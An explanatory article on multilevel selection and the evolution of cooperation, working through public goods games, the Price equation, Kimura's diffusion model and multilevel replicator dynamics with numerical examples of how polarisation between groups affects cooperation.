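# Group selection and the polarisation of cooperation between groups

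## Cooperation and selection in a population divided into groups

Group selection is natural selection acting on differences between groups. Some groups grow, split or outlast others because of how their members behave, and the behaviour of the successful groups becomes more common in the whole population. Biologists have used the idea mainly to explain cooperation, which is behaviour that puts an individual at some disadvantage and benefits those around it. Charles Darwin raised the idea in *The Descent of Man* (1871), in a passage that the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha quotes. Darwin wrote that a tribe whose members readily sacrificed themselves for the common good "would be victorious over most other tribes; and this ...".

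But such a tribe also contains people who benefit from the victory without fighting, and they will tend to leave more children than those who fight. Richard Dawkins named this problem "subversion from within". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives it as the main weakness biologists saw in group selection from the 1960s, when the idea fell into disrepute. Later work revived group selection in a more careful form, multilevel selection, in which selection acts within and between groups at the same time. Selfish individuals outreproduce cooperative ones within every group, while cooperative groups outcompete selfish groups, and the outcome depends on the relative sizes of the two effects.

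### The games

Most of the theory uses the public goods game, in which each member of a group either cooperates or defects. A *cooperator* gives up an amount c to produce a larger benefit b, which the whole group shares. A *defector* gives up nothing but still receives its share. If x is the group's share of cooperators, every member receives bx, so a defector's payoff is bx and a cooperator's is bx − c. The defector's payoff is higher by c whatever the others do. But the group's average payoff is (b − c)x, which rises with every additional cooperator.

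The Prisoner's Dilemma is the same conflict between two players:

| Payoff to the row player | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | b − c | −c |
| Defects | b | 0 |

Defecting gives a higher payoff against either kind of partner, but two defectors get nothing, whereas two cooperators get b − c each. If the members of a large group meet in pairs at random, the average payoffs are again bx − c for cooperators and bx for defectors, so theorists use the two games interchangeably.

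The public goods game differs in that a cooperator gets back a share of its own contribution, b/N in a group of N members. With b = 0.5 and a cost of c = 0.1, that share is only 0.005 in a group of 100. In a group of four it is 0.125, which is more than the cost, so an individual that switches to cooperating is better off than before, though still worse off than the defectors in its group. *The role of the ecological scaffold* uses the standard terms, calling altruism "strong" if switching to it lowers an individual's own fitness and "weak" otherwise. Strong altruism is the hard case and the one that matters here.

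To turn the game into a model of evolution, let payoffs set the rate at which individuals reproduce (or, among people, the rate at which others imitate them). In a single well-mixed group the share of cooperators then changes at the rate

dx/dt = −cx(1 − x)

which is negative for any mixture. As Cremer, Melbinger and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation in Microbial Populations*, point out, cooperators die out from every starting point. The benefit b has dropped out of the equation altogether, because inside one group everybody enjoys it equally.

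Their main example is *Pseudomonas* bacteria, which release pyoverdine when iron is scarce. This molecule captures iron, and neighbouring cells can use it whether or not they make it themselves. Making it takes resources that a cell could otherwise use to grow. Producers grow faster than non-producers when the two are kept apart, but more slowly when they are grown together.

### What can happen to a group

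*Within-group selection* is the change in the share of cooperators that occurs because members of the same group reproduce at different rates. *Between-group selection* is the change that occurs because groups fare differently. A cooperative group may grow faster than others, or sooner reach the size at which it splits in two (*fission*). Groups may also die out, either at random, regardless of how cooperative they are, or selectively, with uncooperative groups dying out more often. One group may conquer another and settle its territory. Individuals also migrate between groups, and because they carry their behaviour with them, migration ordinarily makes groups more alike.

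Models differ in which of these events they include. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman, 2021) simulates groups that compete for resources or fight each other directly, and also includes migration. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (Cooney, Levin and colleagues, 2022) combines growth, fission and conquest into a single event in which a group produces a copy of itself that replaces another group. *Group turnover* is the rate at which new groups replace those that die or dissolve. Such models often use N for the size of a group, G for the number of groups, and m for the share of a group that migrants replace in each generation.

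### Two groups of a hundred

Growth alone is enough to show how the two levels of selection combine. Suppose two groups of 100 contain 80% and 20% cooperators. An individual's fitness, its average number of offspring, is 1 plus its payoff from the public goods game, which gives 1 + bx for defectors and 1 + bx − c for cooperators. Let b = 0.5 and c = 0.1.

| | 80% group | 20% group | Whole population |
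|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Defectors before | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Fitness of a cooperator | 1.3 | 1.0 | |
| Fitness of a defector | 1.4 | 1.1 | |
| Cooperators after | 104 | 20 | 124 |
| Defectors after | 28 | 88 | 116 |
| Share of cooperators after | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

Cooperation has fallen in both groups but risen in the population as a whole, from 50% to 51.7%. This is because the 80% group grew to 132 members and the other only to 108, so the later average gives more weight to the group where cooperators are common. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

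If the groups instead start at 60% and 40% cooperators, with everything else the same, the 60% group grows to 124 members, of whom 72 cooperate (58.1%), and the 40% group grows to 116, of whom 44 cooperate (37.9%). Overall, 116 of the 240 members cooperate, or 48.3%. Both populations started with an average of 50% cooperators, played the same game and had the same total growth, so the smaller gap between the groups is the reason cooperation fell here instead of rising.

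The effect does not depend on a cooperator benefiting from its own help. *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* uses a harsher rule, in which a cheater leaves two offspring, while a cooperator leaves one and helps each of its companions leave one more. Under this rule too, cooperation can rise overall when groups differ widely in their proportion of cooperators, and it falls when the proportions are similar.

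### Splitting the change into two parts

George Price, a chemist who took up evolutionary theory late in life, found a way to separate the two effects exactly. Write W for the average fitness in a group, w for the average fitness in the whole population, and p for the population's share of cooperators. After one generation each group's weight in the population has changed by the factor W/w, and its share of cooperators has moved from x to x + Δx. The new overall share is therefore the average of W(x + Δx), divided by w, where the average counts each group in proportion to its starting size. Subtract the old share p, multiply through by w, and the result is the two-level *Price equation*:

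w Δp = Cov(W, x) + E(W Δx)

Cov(W, x) measures between-group selection. It is the covariance, across groups, between fitness and the share of cooperators, and it is positive when more cooperative groups grow faster. E(W Δx) is the average change in that share within groups, weighted by how much each group grows. In this game it is negative whenever any group is mixed.

For the groups at 80% and 20%, fitness W is 1.32 and 1.08, and the average w is 1.2. Each group differs from the average by 0.12 in fitness and 0.3 in cooperation, in the same direction, so the covariance is 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.036. Dividing by 1.2 gives a gain of 3.0 percentage points between groups. Within each group, W Δx is −0.016, and dividing by 1.2 gives a loss of 1.3 points. Together they give the rise of 1.7 points found by the head count. For the groups at 60% and 40%, the gain between groups shrinks to 0.3 points and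 the loss within them grows to 2.0.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the Price equation is an identity. It follows from the definitions of the averages, so it holds for any population and predicts nothing without fitness values. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, observe that the algebra does not establish whether the equation's two terms represent separate causes.

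### The condition bF > c

With the fitnesses of this game filled in, the equation yields a simple rule. Let V be the variance of x across groups.

The average fitness W in a group is 1 + (b − c)x, so the covariance between W and x, which is the gain from selection between groups, is (b − c)V.

Cooperators make up a share x of a group's members, and a cooperator's fitness is c(1 − x) below the group's average, so W Δx = −cx(1 − x). The average of x(1 − x) over groups is p(1 − p) − V, which makes the loss within groups c[p(1 − p) − V].

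Put together:

w Δp = (b − c)V − c[p(1 − p) − V] = bV − cp(1 − p)

Cooperation increases when the right-hand side is positive. The quantity p(1 − p) is the largest variance that groups with mean p can have, and they reach it only if each group consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors. Define

F = V / [p(1 − p)]

which runs from 0, when all groups have the same make-up, to 1, when every group is uniform. The condition becomes

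**bF > c**

For the groups at 80% and 20%, V is 0.09 and p(1 − p) is 0.25, so F = 0.36 and bF = 0.18, which is above the cost of 0.1. For the groups at 60% and 40%, F = 0.04 and bF = 0.02, which is below the cost. The break-even value is F = c/b = 0.2, which two groups of equal size reach at about 72% and 28%.

Population geneticists know F as F_ST, the variance between groups as a fraction of total variance. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, trace the threshold to the biologist W. D. Hamilton and note that p enters it only through F. The condition is therefore the same for populations with 10% and 50% cooperators if their F is the same. Cremer and colleagues write the condition with the ratio of variance between groups to average variance within them in place of F, and the group's net gain b − c in place of b. For this game the two versions are algebraically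 equivalent.

The rule bF > c holds only if b and c are fixed. Cremer and colleagues describe yeast that digest sugar outside the cell and share most of the product with their neighbours. Growth does not rise in proportion to the sugar available, and producers do better than cheaters when cheaters are common. Both b and c then change with the make-up of the group, and so does the threshold. Beheim and Bell show that where people gain mainly by doing the same thing as one another, or by doing different and complementary things, larger differences between groups can slow the spread of behaviour that benefits the group. The rule therefore applies to the strict dilemma, in which defecting always benefits the individual and harms the group, and which is also the case where cooperation most needs explaining.

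### Polarisation

A population is *polarised* when most of its groups are either highly cooperative or largely uncooperative and few lie between. One can tell almost nothing about polarisation from the *mean level of cooperation*, which is the share of cooperators in the whole population. The mean can be 50% both when every group is half cooperators and when half the groups consist entirely of cooperators and the rest have none.

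Four pairs of equal-sized groups, all with a mean of 50% and all playing the game above, show how much the spread matters:

| Cooperators in the two groups | F | Change between groups (points) | Change within groups (points) | Mean after one generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | −2.1 | 47.9% |
| 60% and 40% | 0.04 | +0.3 | −2.0 | 48.3% |
| 80% and 20% | 0.36 | +3.0 | −1.3 | 51.7% |
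| 100% and 0% | 1 | +8.3 | 0 | 58.3% |

Polarisation helps cooperation in two ways. First, it widens the differences in growth between groups. Variance increases with the square of the distance from the mean, so tripling that distance from 10 points to 30 multiplies the gain between groups by nine. Second, it reduces the exploitation of cooperators. Selection within groups works fastest on an even mixture of cooperators and defectors, and a polarised population has few such groups. Groups of nearly all cooperators contain few defectors to exploit them, and groups of nearly all defectors have few cooperators left to lose.

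F and polarisation are closely related but different. A population with many groups, spread evenly over the whole range from no cooperators to all cooperators, has an F of one third. A population with half its groups at 79% cooperators and half at 21% has practically the same F and the same mean, and so the same prospects over the next generation. Only the population with two clusters is polarised. A high F does force groups towards the extremes, and at F = 1 every group has either all cooperators or none. At middling values, the whole distribution is needed to tell whether a population is polarised.

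### Why the gain does not last

If the two groups at 80% and 20% cooperators keep growing by the same rule, without splitting, dying or exchanging members, the overall share of cooperators rises for eight generations and peaks at 59.1%. It is back below 50% by the eighteenth generation and continues to fall towards zero.

Cooperation stops rising because F has dropped from 0.36 to 0.19, just under the break-even value of 0.2. At the peak, the more cooperative group makes up 84% of the population, so it has little left to outgrow, and its own share of cooperators has slipped from 80% to 69%. Between-group selection has reduced the differences between groups that it depends on, while within-group selection continues in both groups as before. Cremer and colleagues find the same transient rise in their models of growing bacterial populations and conclude that cooperation lasts only if some mechanism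 keeps renewing the differences between groups.

Re-forming groups of this size at random does not make them differ enough for cooperation to spread. According to *The concurrent evolution of cooperation and the population structures that support it* (2012), the variance between randomly formed groups is inversely proportional to the number of founders, which gives an F of about 0.01 for groups of 100. Conformity could make groups differ much more. Odouard and colleagues argue that if people copy the majority around them, a group with 60% cooperators moves towards full cooperation and a group with 40% towards full defection. This would move a population from the second row of the table towards the last, from a loss of 1.7 points per generation to a gain of 8.3.

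## Theory for small groups: chance, migration and the split between groups

Chance also makes groups diverge, even where nobody conforms to the majority. Suppose each member of a group's new generation is the offspring of a randomly chosen member of the old one and behaves as its parent did. In a group of N members with a share x of cooperators, the new share is x on average, with a variance of x(1 − x)/N. If half the members are cooperators, the standard deviation per generation is 7 percentage points in a group of 50 and 2.2 in a group of 500. Geneticists call this sampling scheme the Wright-Fisher model and the random change in the share *drift*.

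Drift favours neither cooperators nor defectors, but once a group has lost all of one type, only mutation or migration can bring that type back. Without them, every group eventually becomes all cooperators or all defectors. In each generation, sampling turns an average of 1/N of the remaining variance within groups into variance between them, so if all groups start alike, F after t generations is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^t. F passes one half after 35 generations in groups of 50, and after 347 in groups of 500.

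Selection within groups favours defection. If a defector has 1 + s offspring for every one that a cooperator has, the share of cooperators, x, falls by about sx(1 − x) per generation. With s = 0.02, that is half a percentage point in an evenly mixed group. In a group of 50, the random change in a single generation is typically much larger, but random changes partly cancel over the generations, while the effects of selection add up. The product S = 2Ns, where N is group size, measures the long-run strength of selection relative to chance. An isolated group that starts with half cooperators ends up with only cooperators with probability 1/(1 + e^(S/2)). For s = 0.02, that probability is 27% in groups of 50 and about one in 22,000 in groups of 500.

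### Groups without migration

A fully cooperative group has no defectors left to undermine it. If such groups survive or multiply even slightly better than others, they should eventually take over, no matter how strongly selection favours defectors within mixed groups. Velleret (2019), in *Two level natural selection with a quasi-stationarity approach*, proves this for infinitely many groups with drift and no migration, except when selection between groups strongly favours mixed groups over both all-cooperator and all-defector groups.

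The proof applies to the very long run, and Velleret warns that fully cooperative groups may at first be so rare that all-defector groups dominate for a very long time. With finitely many groups, a fully cooperative one may never form. For example, 100 isolated groups of 500 might each start with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, with s = 0.02. If selection between groups does not favour cooperators along the way, the chance that at least one group becomes fully cooperative is about 1 in 220.

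### What migration does

The usual model of migration is Sewall Wright's island model. In each generation, migrants drawn from the whole population replace a share m of every group. On average, a share x̄ of these migrants cooperate, where x̄ is the population's mean level of cooperation. Migration therefore moves a group's share of cooperators, x, towards the mean by an average of m(x̄ − x) per generation. It also puts a few defectors back into every fully cooperative group.

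Drift and migration between them set a definite level of F. Drift turns a fraction 1/N of the variance within groups into variance between groups, while migration removes a fraction of about 2m of the variance between groups. The two flows balance when (1 − F)/N = 2mF, which gives

F = 1/(1 + 2Nm)

Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2012), in *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow*, use this formula for asexual populations under weak selection. Group size and migration rate affect F only through their product, Nm, the number of migrants a group receives per generation. One migrant every second generation gives an F of 0.5, one per generation gives 0.33 and five per generation give 0.09.

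With b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the rule bF > c requires F to exceed 0.2, so cooperation spreads only if a group receives fewer than two migrants per generation, whatever its size. Such results led most of the field to conclude that even modest migration is a serious problem for altruism, but Schonmann and colleagues dispute this for more complicated games.

### Kimura's equation

In 1983 the population geneticist Motoo Kimura combined drift, migration, selection within groups and group survival in a single equation. In *Nonlinear group survival in Kimura's model for the evolution of altruism* (2013), Fontanari and Serva restate the equation for asexual individuals and solve it by a shorter method than Kimura's.

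The equation tracks φ(x, t), the density of groups that have a share x of cooperators at time t. Write a for the advantage in survival that a group of all cooperators has over a group of all defectors. With time in generations, the equation is

∂φ/∂t = (1/2N) ∂²/∂x² [x(1 − x)φ] + ∂/∂x [(sx(1 − x) + m(x − x̄))φ] + a(x − x̄)φ

- The term with 1/2N is drift. It spreads groups out along the scale from 0 to 1, more slowly the larger they are. The factor x(1 − x) is zero at both ends, so drift cannot move a uniform group.
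- The middle term holds the two steady movements. Selection carries every mixed group towards full defection at the speed sx(1 − x), and migration carries every group towards the mean at a speed proportional to its distance from it.
- The last term is selection between groups. Groups die at a rate that falls in a straight line as x rises, and copies of the surviving groups fill the gaps. Groups with more cooperators than average therefore become more common and the others rarer. The general death rate of groups drops out, and only the difference a matters.

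The model assumes infinitely many groups, so chance affects each group but not the population as a whole. Every group has N members, each of which carries one copy of a single gene and reproduces asexually. N is large enough to treat x as continuous, and s and m are of order 1/N. Migrants are a random sample of the whole population, and there is no mutation.

Kimura's own version was for a diploid, randomly mating species. Shimakura (1985), in *Existence and uniqueness of solutions for a diffusion model of intergroup selection*, proved that Kimura's equation has solutions and, under a stronger assumption, only one for each starting point. Ogura and Shimakura (1987), in *Asymptotic Properties for Kimura's Diffusion Model with Altruistic Allele*, listed the stationary distributions of the diploid version.

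### Who wins

Put each force on the scale of drift by writing A = 2Na, M = 2Nm and S = 2Ns. Fontanari and Serva show that cooperators take over the whole population if

**A > MS**

and defectors take it over if A < MS. The starting point makes no difference, provided that both types are present.

The proof rests on a well-chosen average. Give each group the weight e^(Ax/M), which rises with its share of cooperators, and let Q be the average weight over all groups. Each term of the equation changes Q. With this particular weight, the effect of migration exactly cancels the effect of group survival. The effects of drift and of selection within groups remain, and both are proportional to x(1 − x). Apart from a positive constant, the result is

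dQ/dt = (A − MS) × average of e^(Ax/M) x(1 − x)

The average on the right is positive as long as any group is mixed, so Q either always rises or always falls. If A > MS, Q rises to its largest possible value, e^(A/M), which it reaches only when every group consists entirely of cooperators. If A < MS, Q falls to its smallest possible value, 1, and every group consists entirely of defectors.

The condition in the original quantities, a > 2Nms, also follows from the rule bF > c. Here a is the group's net gain, b − c in the public goods game, and s is the cost c, so the rule becomes (a + s)F > s. Substituting F = 1/(1 + 2Nm), the level that drift and migration produce, gives a > 2Nms.

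For given a and s, the largest group in which cooperation can win is inversely proportional to m, so halving migration allows groups of twice the size. Takeuchi, Mitarai and Kaneko (2021), in *A scaling law of multilevel evolution*, tested a rule of this form in models where mutation takes the place of migration. When individuals either cooperate or defect, mutation pushes every group towards an even mixture, which makes groups more alike, much as migration does. In their simulations of this case, the critical group size came closer to being inversely proportional to the mutation rate as selection weakened. When individuals could cooperate to different degrees, mutation added variation without making groups more alike, and under weak selection the mutation rate hardly affected the critical size. The trade-off between group size and migration in Kimura's model therefore depends on a force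 that keeps groups near a common mean.

### The distribution at the boundary

When A = MS exactly, neither type takes over. The groups settle into a Beta distribution, with density proportional to

x^(Mx̄ − 1) (1 − x)^(M(1 − x̄) − 1)

Neither A nor S appears in it. At the boundary, selection within groups and group survival cancel at every value of x, so drift and migration alone would produce the same distribution for any given mean. F is still 1/(1 + M).

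If both exponents are negative, the distribution is U-shaped, with most groups near full cooperation or full defection. This requires both Mx̄ and M(1 − x̄) to be below 1. At a mean of 50%, M must therefore be below 2, which is fewer than one migrant per group per generation. At M = 2 the groups spread evenly over the whole scale, and above that they bunch around the mean. At a mean of 10%, M must be below 1.11, and with somewhat more migration the groups crowd together only at the uncooperative end.

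Take m = 0.01, s = 0.02 and a mean of 50%, and vary only the size of the groups:

| | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants per group per generation | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| M | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| F | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Groups below 10% or above 90% cooperators | 41% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Groups between 40% and 60% cooperators | 13% | 20% | 47% |
| Survival advantage a at the boundary | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

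Groups of 50 are polarised, but groups of 500 vary so little that selection between them must be ten times as strong as between groups of 50 to offset selection within them.

A value of 0.2 is a demanding requirement. If the whole advantage of cooperative groups comes from dying less often, groups of defectors must die at a rate of at least 0.2 per generation, since the rate for cooperative groups cannot fall below zero. A group of defectors then lasts at most five generations on average, compared with up to fifty when a = 0.02. Fontanari and Serva recall that E. O. Wilson raised this objection to group selection in *Sociobiology* (1975). He argued that groups would have to die at a rate comparable to the strength of selection on individuals, and that evidence for this seemed to be missing. They also use his estimate that most vertebrates have effective group sizes of 10 to 100, which is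 the favourable end of the table.

When A = MS, the quantity Q does not change, so the mean at which a population on this boundary settles depends on where it starts. If all groups of 50 in the example start with exactly 50% cooperators, there is at first no variance between groups for selection to act on. Defectors therefore gain until drift has made the groups differ, and the mean settles at about 38%. For the mean to settle at 50%, the groups would have to start with about 62% cooperators.

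No real population will sit exactly on a boundary, but one close to it moves only slowly towards a uniform population. By the weak-selection approximation in Fontanari and Serva's appendix, if a is 0.022 instead of 0.02 in groups of 50, cooperation takes roughly 4,400 generations to rise from 10% to 90%, and the groups are polarised throughout. So in the linear model polarisation can last a very long time, but it is temporary.

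### When survival does not rise in a straight line

Cooperators' contributions to a group's survival may not be additive, so Fontanari and Serva add a term dx(1 − x) to the survival advantage ax. They define D as 2Nd.

If D is positive, the curve is concave, so the first few cooperators help their group the most and later ones add less. Cooperators and defectors can then coexist permanently over a range of conditions, and the population reaches the same mixture from any start that includes both. With A = M = 1, the linear model has its boundary at S = 1, whereas with D = 0.5 coexistence extends from about S = 0.82 to S = 1.15. Across that range, the mean level of cooperation falls in nearly a straight line from 100% to zero. Diminishing returns therefore help cooperators survive where they would otherwise have disappeared, and defectors survive where cooperators would otherwise have taken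 over.

A population can stay mixed without its individual groups being mixed. Near the two ends of the scale, the density of groups has the same exponents as the Beta distribution. With M = 1, both exponents are negative whatever the mean, so groups are concentrated near both extremes. This lasting polarisation requires both a concave curve and little migration.

In the extreme case of a step function, a group gains the full survival advantage if at least half its members cooperate, and none otherwise. Fontanari and Serva solved this case numerically and again found lasting coexistence. But as selection against cooperators grows, the mean frequency of cooperators now drops suddenly from a positive level to zero instead of declining smoothly, and the drop is larger with more migration. Cooperation can get started even if every group begins below one half, because drift will carry a few groups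 over the threshold.

The outcome also depends on where the step lies, that is, on how many cooperators a group needs to gain its advantage. *The selection of altruistic behaviour* (Donato, Peliti and Serva, 1996) modelled groups of about 20 that grew, split when they became too large and exchanged no migrants. When the minimum was four cooperators, only uniform groups eventually remained, and they were cooperative if the group's advantage outweighed the disadvantage to the individual cooperator. When the minimum was one, two or three, mixed groups could persist alongside uniform ones. A group with one or two cooperators then received the full benefit even though most of its members did not cooperate. Mixed groups kept becoming uniform by chance, so they persisted only if they multiplied fast enough to replace those lost.

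The game itself can also supply the curve. Schonmann and colleagues let the members of a group play the public goods game many times over. Cooperators contribute in the first round, and afterwards only if the share of the group that contributed last time was at least c/b, the point at which contributing pays for itself. Where cooperators are few they soon stop, so they lose little, and where chance has gathered many of them they go on benefiting for the rest of their lives. For large groups and weak selection, rare cooperators spread if

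F + (T − 1)F(1 − c/b)^(1/F) > c/b

where T is the number of rounds. With one round this is the familiar F > c/b. For c/b = 0.2, ten rounds bring the required F down from 0.2 to about 0.1, and a hundred rounds to about 0.06. A group can then take in nearly eight migrants per generation instead of two. Defectors still do better than cooperators in every group, so the result does not depend on making cooperation pay for the individual. It does need individuals that respond to how much the others contribute, which is more than Kimura's model assumes of them.

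### Split groups and alternative outcomes

If D is negative, the curve is convex, so each additional cooperator adds more to the group than the last. Cooperators and defectors then no longer coexist. If the curve bends enough, the population can end up with all cooperators or all defectors, depending on where it started.

For weak selection Fontanari and Serva find the dividing line at a mean of

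1/2 + (M + 2)(A − MS)/(2MD)

provided that this lies between 0 and 1. With M = 1, A − MS = 0.01 and D = −0.06, it comes to 25%. If more than a quarter of the population cooperates at the start, everyone ends up cooperating, and if less than a quarter does, everyone ends up defecting. They derive this only for small values of A, S and D, and their map of where it happens under stronger selection is a conjecture.

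A population with two possible end states is easy to confuse with a polarised one, because both involve two extremes. In a polarised population the extremes exist side by side, whereas in a population with two possible end states all groups end up alike, and the other extreme would appear only in a second population that had started differently. Someone surveying groups from several separate populations could mistake one for the other.

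Polarisation between groups and the existence of two end states don't imply each other. The concave curve with M = 1 gives polarised groups but only one end state. The convex curve gives two end states, but F is undefined in both because there is no variation left to divide within and between groups.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Several of Kimura's assumptions matter little when selection is weak. Schonmann, Vicente and Boyd (2012), in *Invasion, polymorphic equilibria and fixation of a mutant social allele*, let groups compete only occasionally, vary slightly in size, and settle empty sites in different ways. The possible end states and their stability stayed the same. With linear payoffs, one type or the other always took over. With repeated games or thresholds, the outcome could depend on migration: cooperators took over when it was low, coexisted with defectors when it was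 intermediate, and could not invade when it was high.

The number of migrants at which groups are still polarised depends on how a group replaces its members. In the Moran model, individuals die and reproduce one at a time, and drift is twice as strong for a given N. *Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games* (Kroumi, 2025) derives the Beta distribution for such groups without selection, with Nm in place of 2Nm. At a mean of 50%, groups are then polarised with up to two migrants per generation instead of one.

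The assumption that migration is random matters more. In Kroumi's model, cooperators' offspring leave more often when their group contains many defectors, while defectors' offspring leave at a constant rate. If cooperators respond to even a few defectors, a single cooperator's descendants have a better chance of taking over the population. If they respond only when defectors are common, the extra movement lowers that chance. Kroumi attributes this to cooperators leaving too late to escape exploitation and gather in cooperative groups. Both effects weaken when everyone migrates often.

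Kimura's model assumes infinitely many groups, but real populations have a finite number, G. Without mutation, chance eventually makes a finite population uniform, even under conditions that would keep both types in an infinite one. When G is large, this can take so long that the infinite model predicts what an observer would see better than the eventual uniform state does.

The assumption about group size limits these results most. For fixed m and s, the advantage a that cooperators need grows in proportion to N, and the spread that drift maintains shrinks towards zero. In very large groups, the drift term drops out of the equation, and a related distribution of groups then depends on selection and on how the groups started.

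## Theory for large groups: what sets the long-run level of cooperation

In groups too large for drift to matter, selection between groups can act only on the differences that the groups started with.

### The multilevel replicator equation

The best-studied model of this kind is motivated by disease. A virus strain that multiplies quickly will take over inside its host, but it may make the host too ill to pass it on. *Scaling limits of a model for selection at two scales* (Luo and Mattingly, 2015) represents this as a population of groups in which two kinds of event occur at random times. Either an individual reproduces and its offspring replaces a random member of the same group, or a whole group copies itself and the copy replaces a random group. Defectors reproduce faster than cooperators, and groups with more cooperators copy themselves faster.

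Cooney (2018), in *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games*, let the payoffs of a game set both rates. In a group with a share x of cooperators, a cooperator earns πC(x), a defector earns πD(x), and the average member earns G(x). (G here is a payoff, not the number of groups.) Cooney first let the number of groups grow without limit, which removes chance from the population as a whole, and then let the groups themselves grow, which removes drift. What remains is the multilevel replicator equation for f(x, t), the density of groups with a share x of cooperators at time t:

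∂f/∂t = ∂/∂x [x(1 − x)(πD(x) − πC(x)) f] + λ[G(x) − Ḡ] f

The first term moves every mixed group towards full defection, as if the group were isolated. The second term makes groups with above-average payoffs more common and the others rarer, where Ḡ is the average payoff over all groups. If G increases linearly with x, the equation is Kimura's without drift or migration.

The number λ is the strength of between-group selection relative to within-group selection. It is large if groups often copy themselves, if payoffs strongly affect how often they do so, or if payoffs only weakly affect the reproduction of individuals. If groups replace one another twice as often and nothing else changes, λ doubles.

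### The threshold for cooperation

Any group with some defectors in it will eventually consist almost entirely of defectors. Cooperation can last only if a few groups start so close to full cooperation that they have time to multiply before defectors take over. θ (a Hölder exponent) measures how rare such groups are at the start. For small y, the initial fraction of groups with a share of defectors below y is roughly proportional to y^θ.

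In the simplest starting distributions, that fraction is exactly y^θ. If θ = 0.5, a tenth of groups start with fewer than 1% defectors. If θ = 1, groups start evenly spread between no defectors and all defectors, so 1% of them are that cooperative. If θ = 2, only one group in 10,000 is.

Near full cooperation, a group's share of defectors grows exponentially at the rate πD(1) − πC(1), which is the advantage of a lone defector among cooperators. Call this rate h. A group that is still mostly cooperative at time t must have started with a share of defectors below roughly e^(−ht), and the fraction of groups that did so is roughly e^(−θht). These groups have meanwhile multiplied at the rate λG(1), compared with λG(0) for groups of defectors. They keep pace if λG(1) − θh is greater than λG(0), or in other words if λ exceeds

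**λ\* = θ(πD(1) − πC(1)) / (G(1) − G(0))**

The average payoff follows from the same comparison. If new copies joined the population without replacing other groups, the number of groups would grow at λ times the average payoff. In the long run, it would grow at the faster of the two rates, λG(1) − θh and λG(0). Dividing by λ gives the long-run average payoff, which is G(0) below the threshold and, above it,

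**Ḡ = G(1) − (θ/λ)(πD(1) − πC(1))**

In *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection*, Cooney and Mori (2022) turn this reasoning into a proof for any smooth payoffs where defectors always do better than cooperators in their own group and a group of all cooperators does better than a group of all defectors. Below λ\*, every group ends up with only defectors, while above it the population settles into a steady distribution of groups with some cooperation.

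In the Prisoner's Dilemma with benefit b and cost c, also called the donation game, πD(1) − πC(1) is c and G(1) − G(0) is b − c. Define

k = λ(b − c)/c

as the advantage of cooperative groups divided by the advantage of defectors within a group. Cooperation then survives if k > θ, and its long-run mean level is

**1 − θ/k**

With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, the threshold is λ = 0.5. The mean level of cooperation is 50% at λ = 1, 75% at λ = 2 and 95% at λ = 10. Each doubling of λ halves the gap to full cooperation, so further increases in group turnover raise cooperation by less and less.

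The condition k > θ is equivalent to b/c > 1 + θ/λ, and Cooney and colleagues work out how this changes when cooperators have other advantages. When λ = θ = 1, b must be more than twice c. If a quarter of all encounters are between individuals of the same type, b only has to be more than 1.6 times c. With the same assortment in a single group that faces no competition from others, b would have to be more than four times c.

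In some network models, individuals interact only with fixed neighbours, and when an individual dies, its neighbours compete to replace it. Within a single group, cooperation then does best when everyone has few neighbours. But with competition between groups, the network makes cooperation easier only if each individual has more than 2λ/θ neighbours. The effect is modest. For λ = 2 and θ = 1, the required b/c is 1.5 without a network, 1.55 with three neighbours and 1.48 with eight.

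Cooney and Mori also allow groups to play different games, and find that the type of group with the highest long-run growth rate takes over. Suppose λ = θ = 1, and some groups play with b = 3 and c = 1 while others play with b = 4 and c = 2. An all-cooperator group earns 2 per member in both games. But the growth rate λG(1) − θh is 2 − 1 = 1 in the first game and 2 − 2 = 0 in the second, so the groups playing the first game take over because the temptation to defect is smaller.

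### One mean, two distributions

To find the steady distribution for the donation game, set ∂f/∂t to zero and divide by c:

d/dx [x(1 − x) f] + k(x − x̄) f = 0

where x̄ is the mean level of cooperation. Try a Beta distribution, with f proportional to x^(u − 1)(1 − x)^(v − 1). The first term becomes [u(1 − x) − vx] f, and the two terms cancel at every x only if u + v = k and u = kx̄.

This leaves v free to take any value between 0 and k, so the equation has infinitely many steady states, each with a different mean. The starting distribution determines which of them the population reaches. Near full cooperation, selection within groups stretches the distribution evenly and selection between groups multiplies it by a common factor, so the exponent there never changes and v must equal θ. Luo and Mattingly prove that whenever k > θ the groups do converge to

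**Beta(k − θ, θ)**

whose mean is 1 − θ/k.

For this distribution, F is 1/(1 + k). When λ = 1, that equals c/b, the break-even value in the rule bF > c. In the example of two growing groups that started at 80% and 20% cooperators, F only passed through this value before cooperation declined. Here F stays at it, because at any time some groups that started even closer to full cooperation are only beginning to lose their cooperators.

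With b = 3 and c = 1, the formula gives two populations with the same mean but very different groups:

| | λ = 0.5, θ = 0.5 | λ = 2, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| k | 1 | 4 |
| Steady distribution | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(2, 2) |
| Mean level of cooperation | 50% | 50% |
| F | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Groups below 10% or above 90% cooperators | 41% | 6% |
| Groups between 40% and 60% cooperators | 13% | 30% |

The first population is polarised, whereas most groups in the second are near the middle. Both have the same mean because the mean depends only on the ratio θ/k, while the shape of the distribution depends on θ and k separately.

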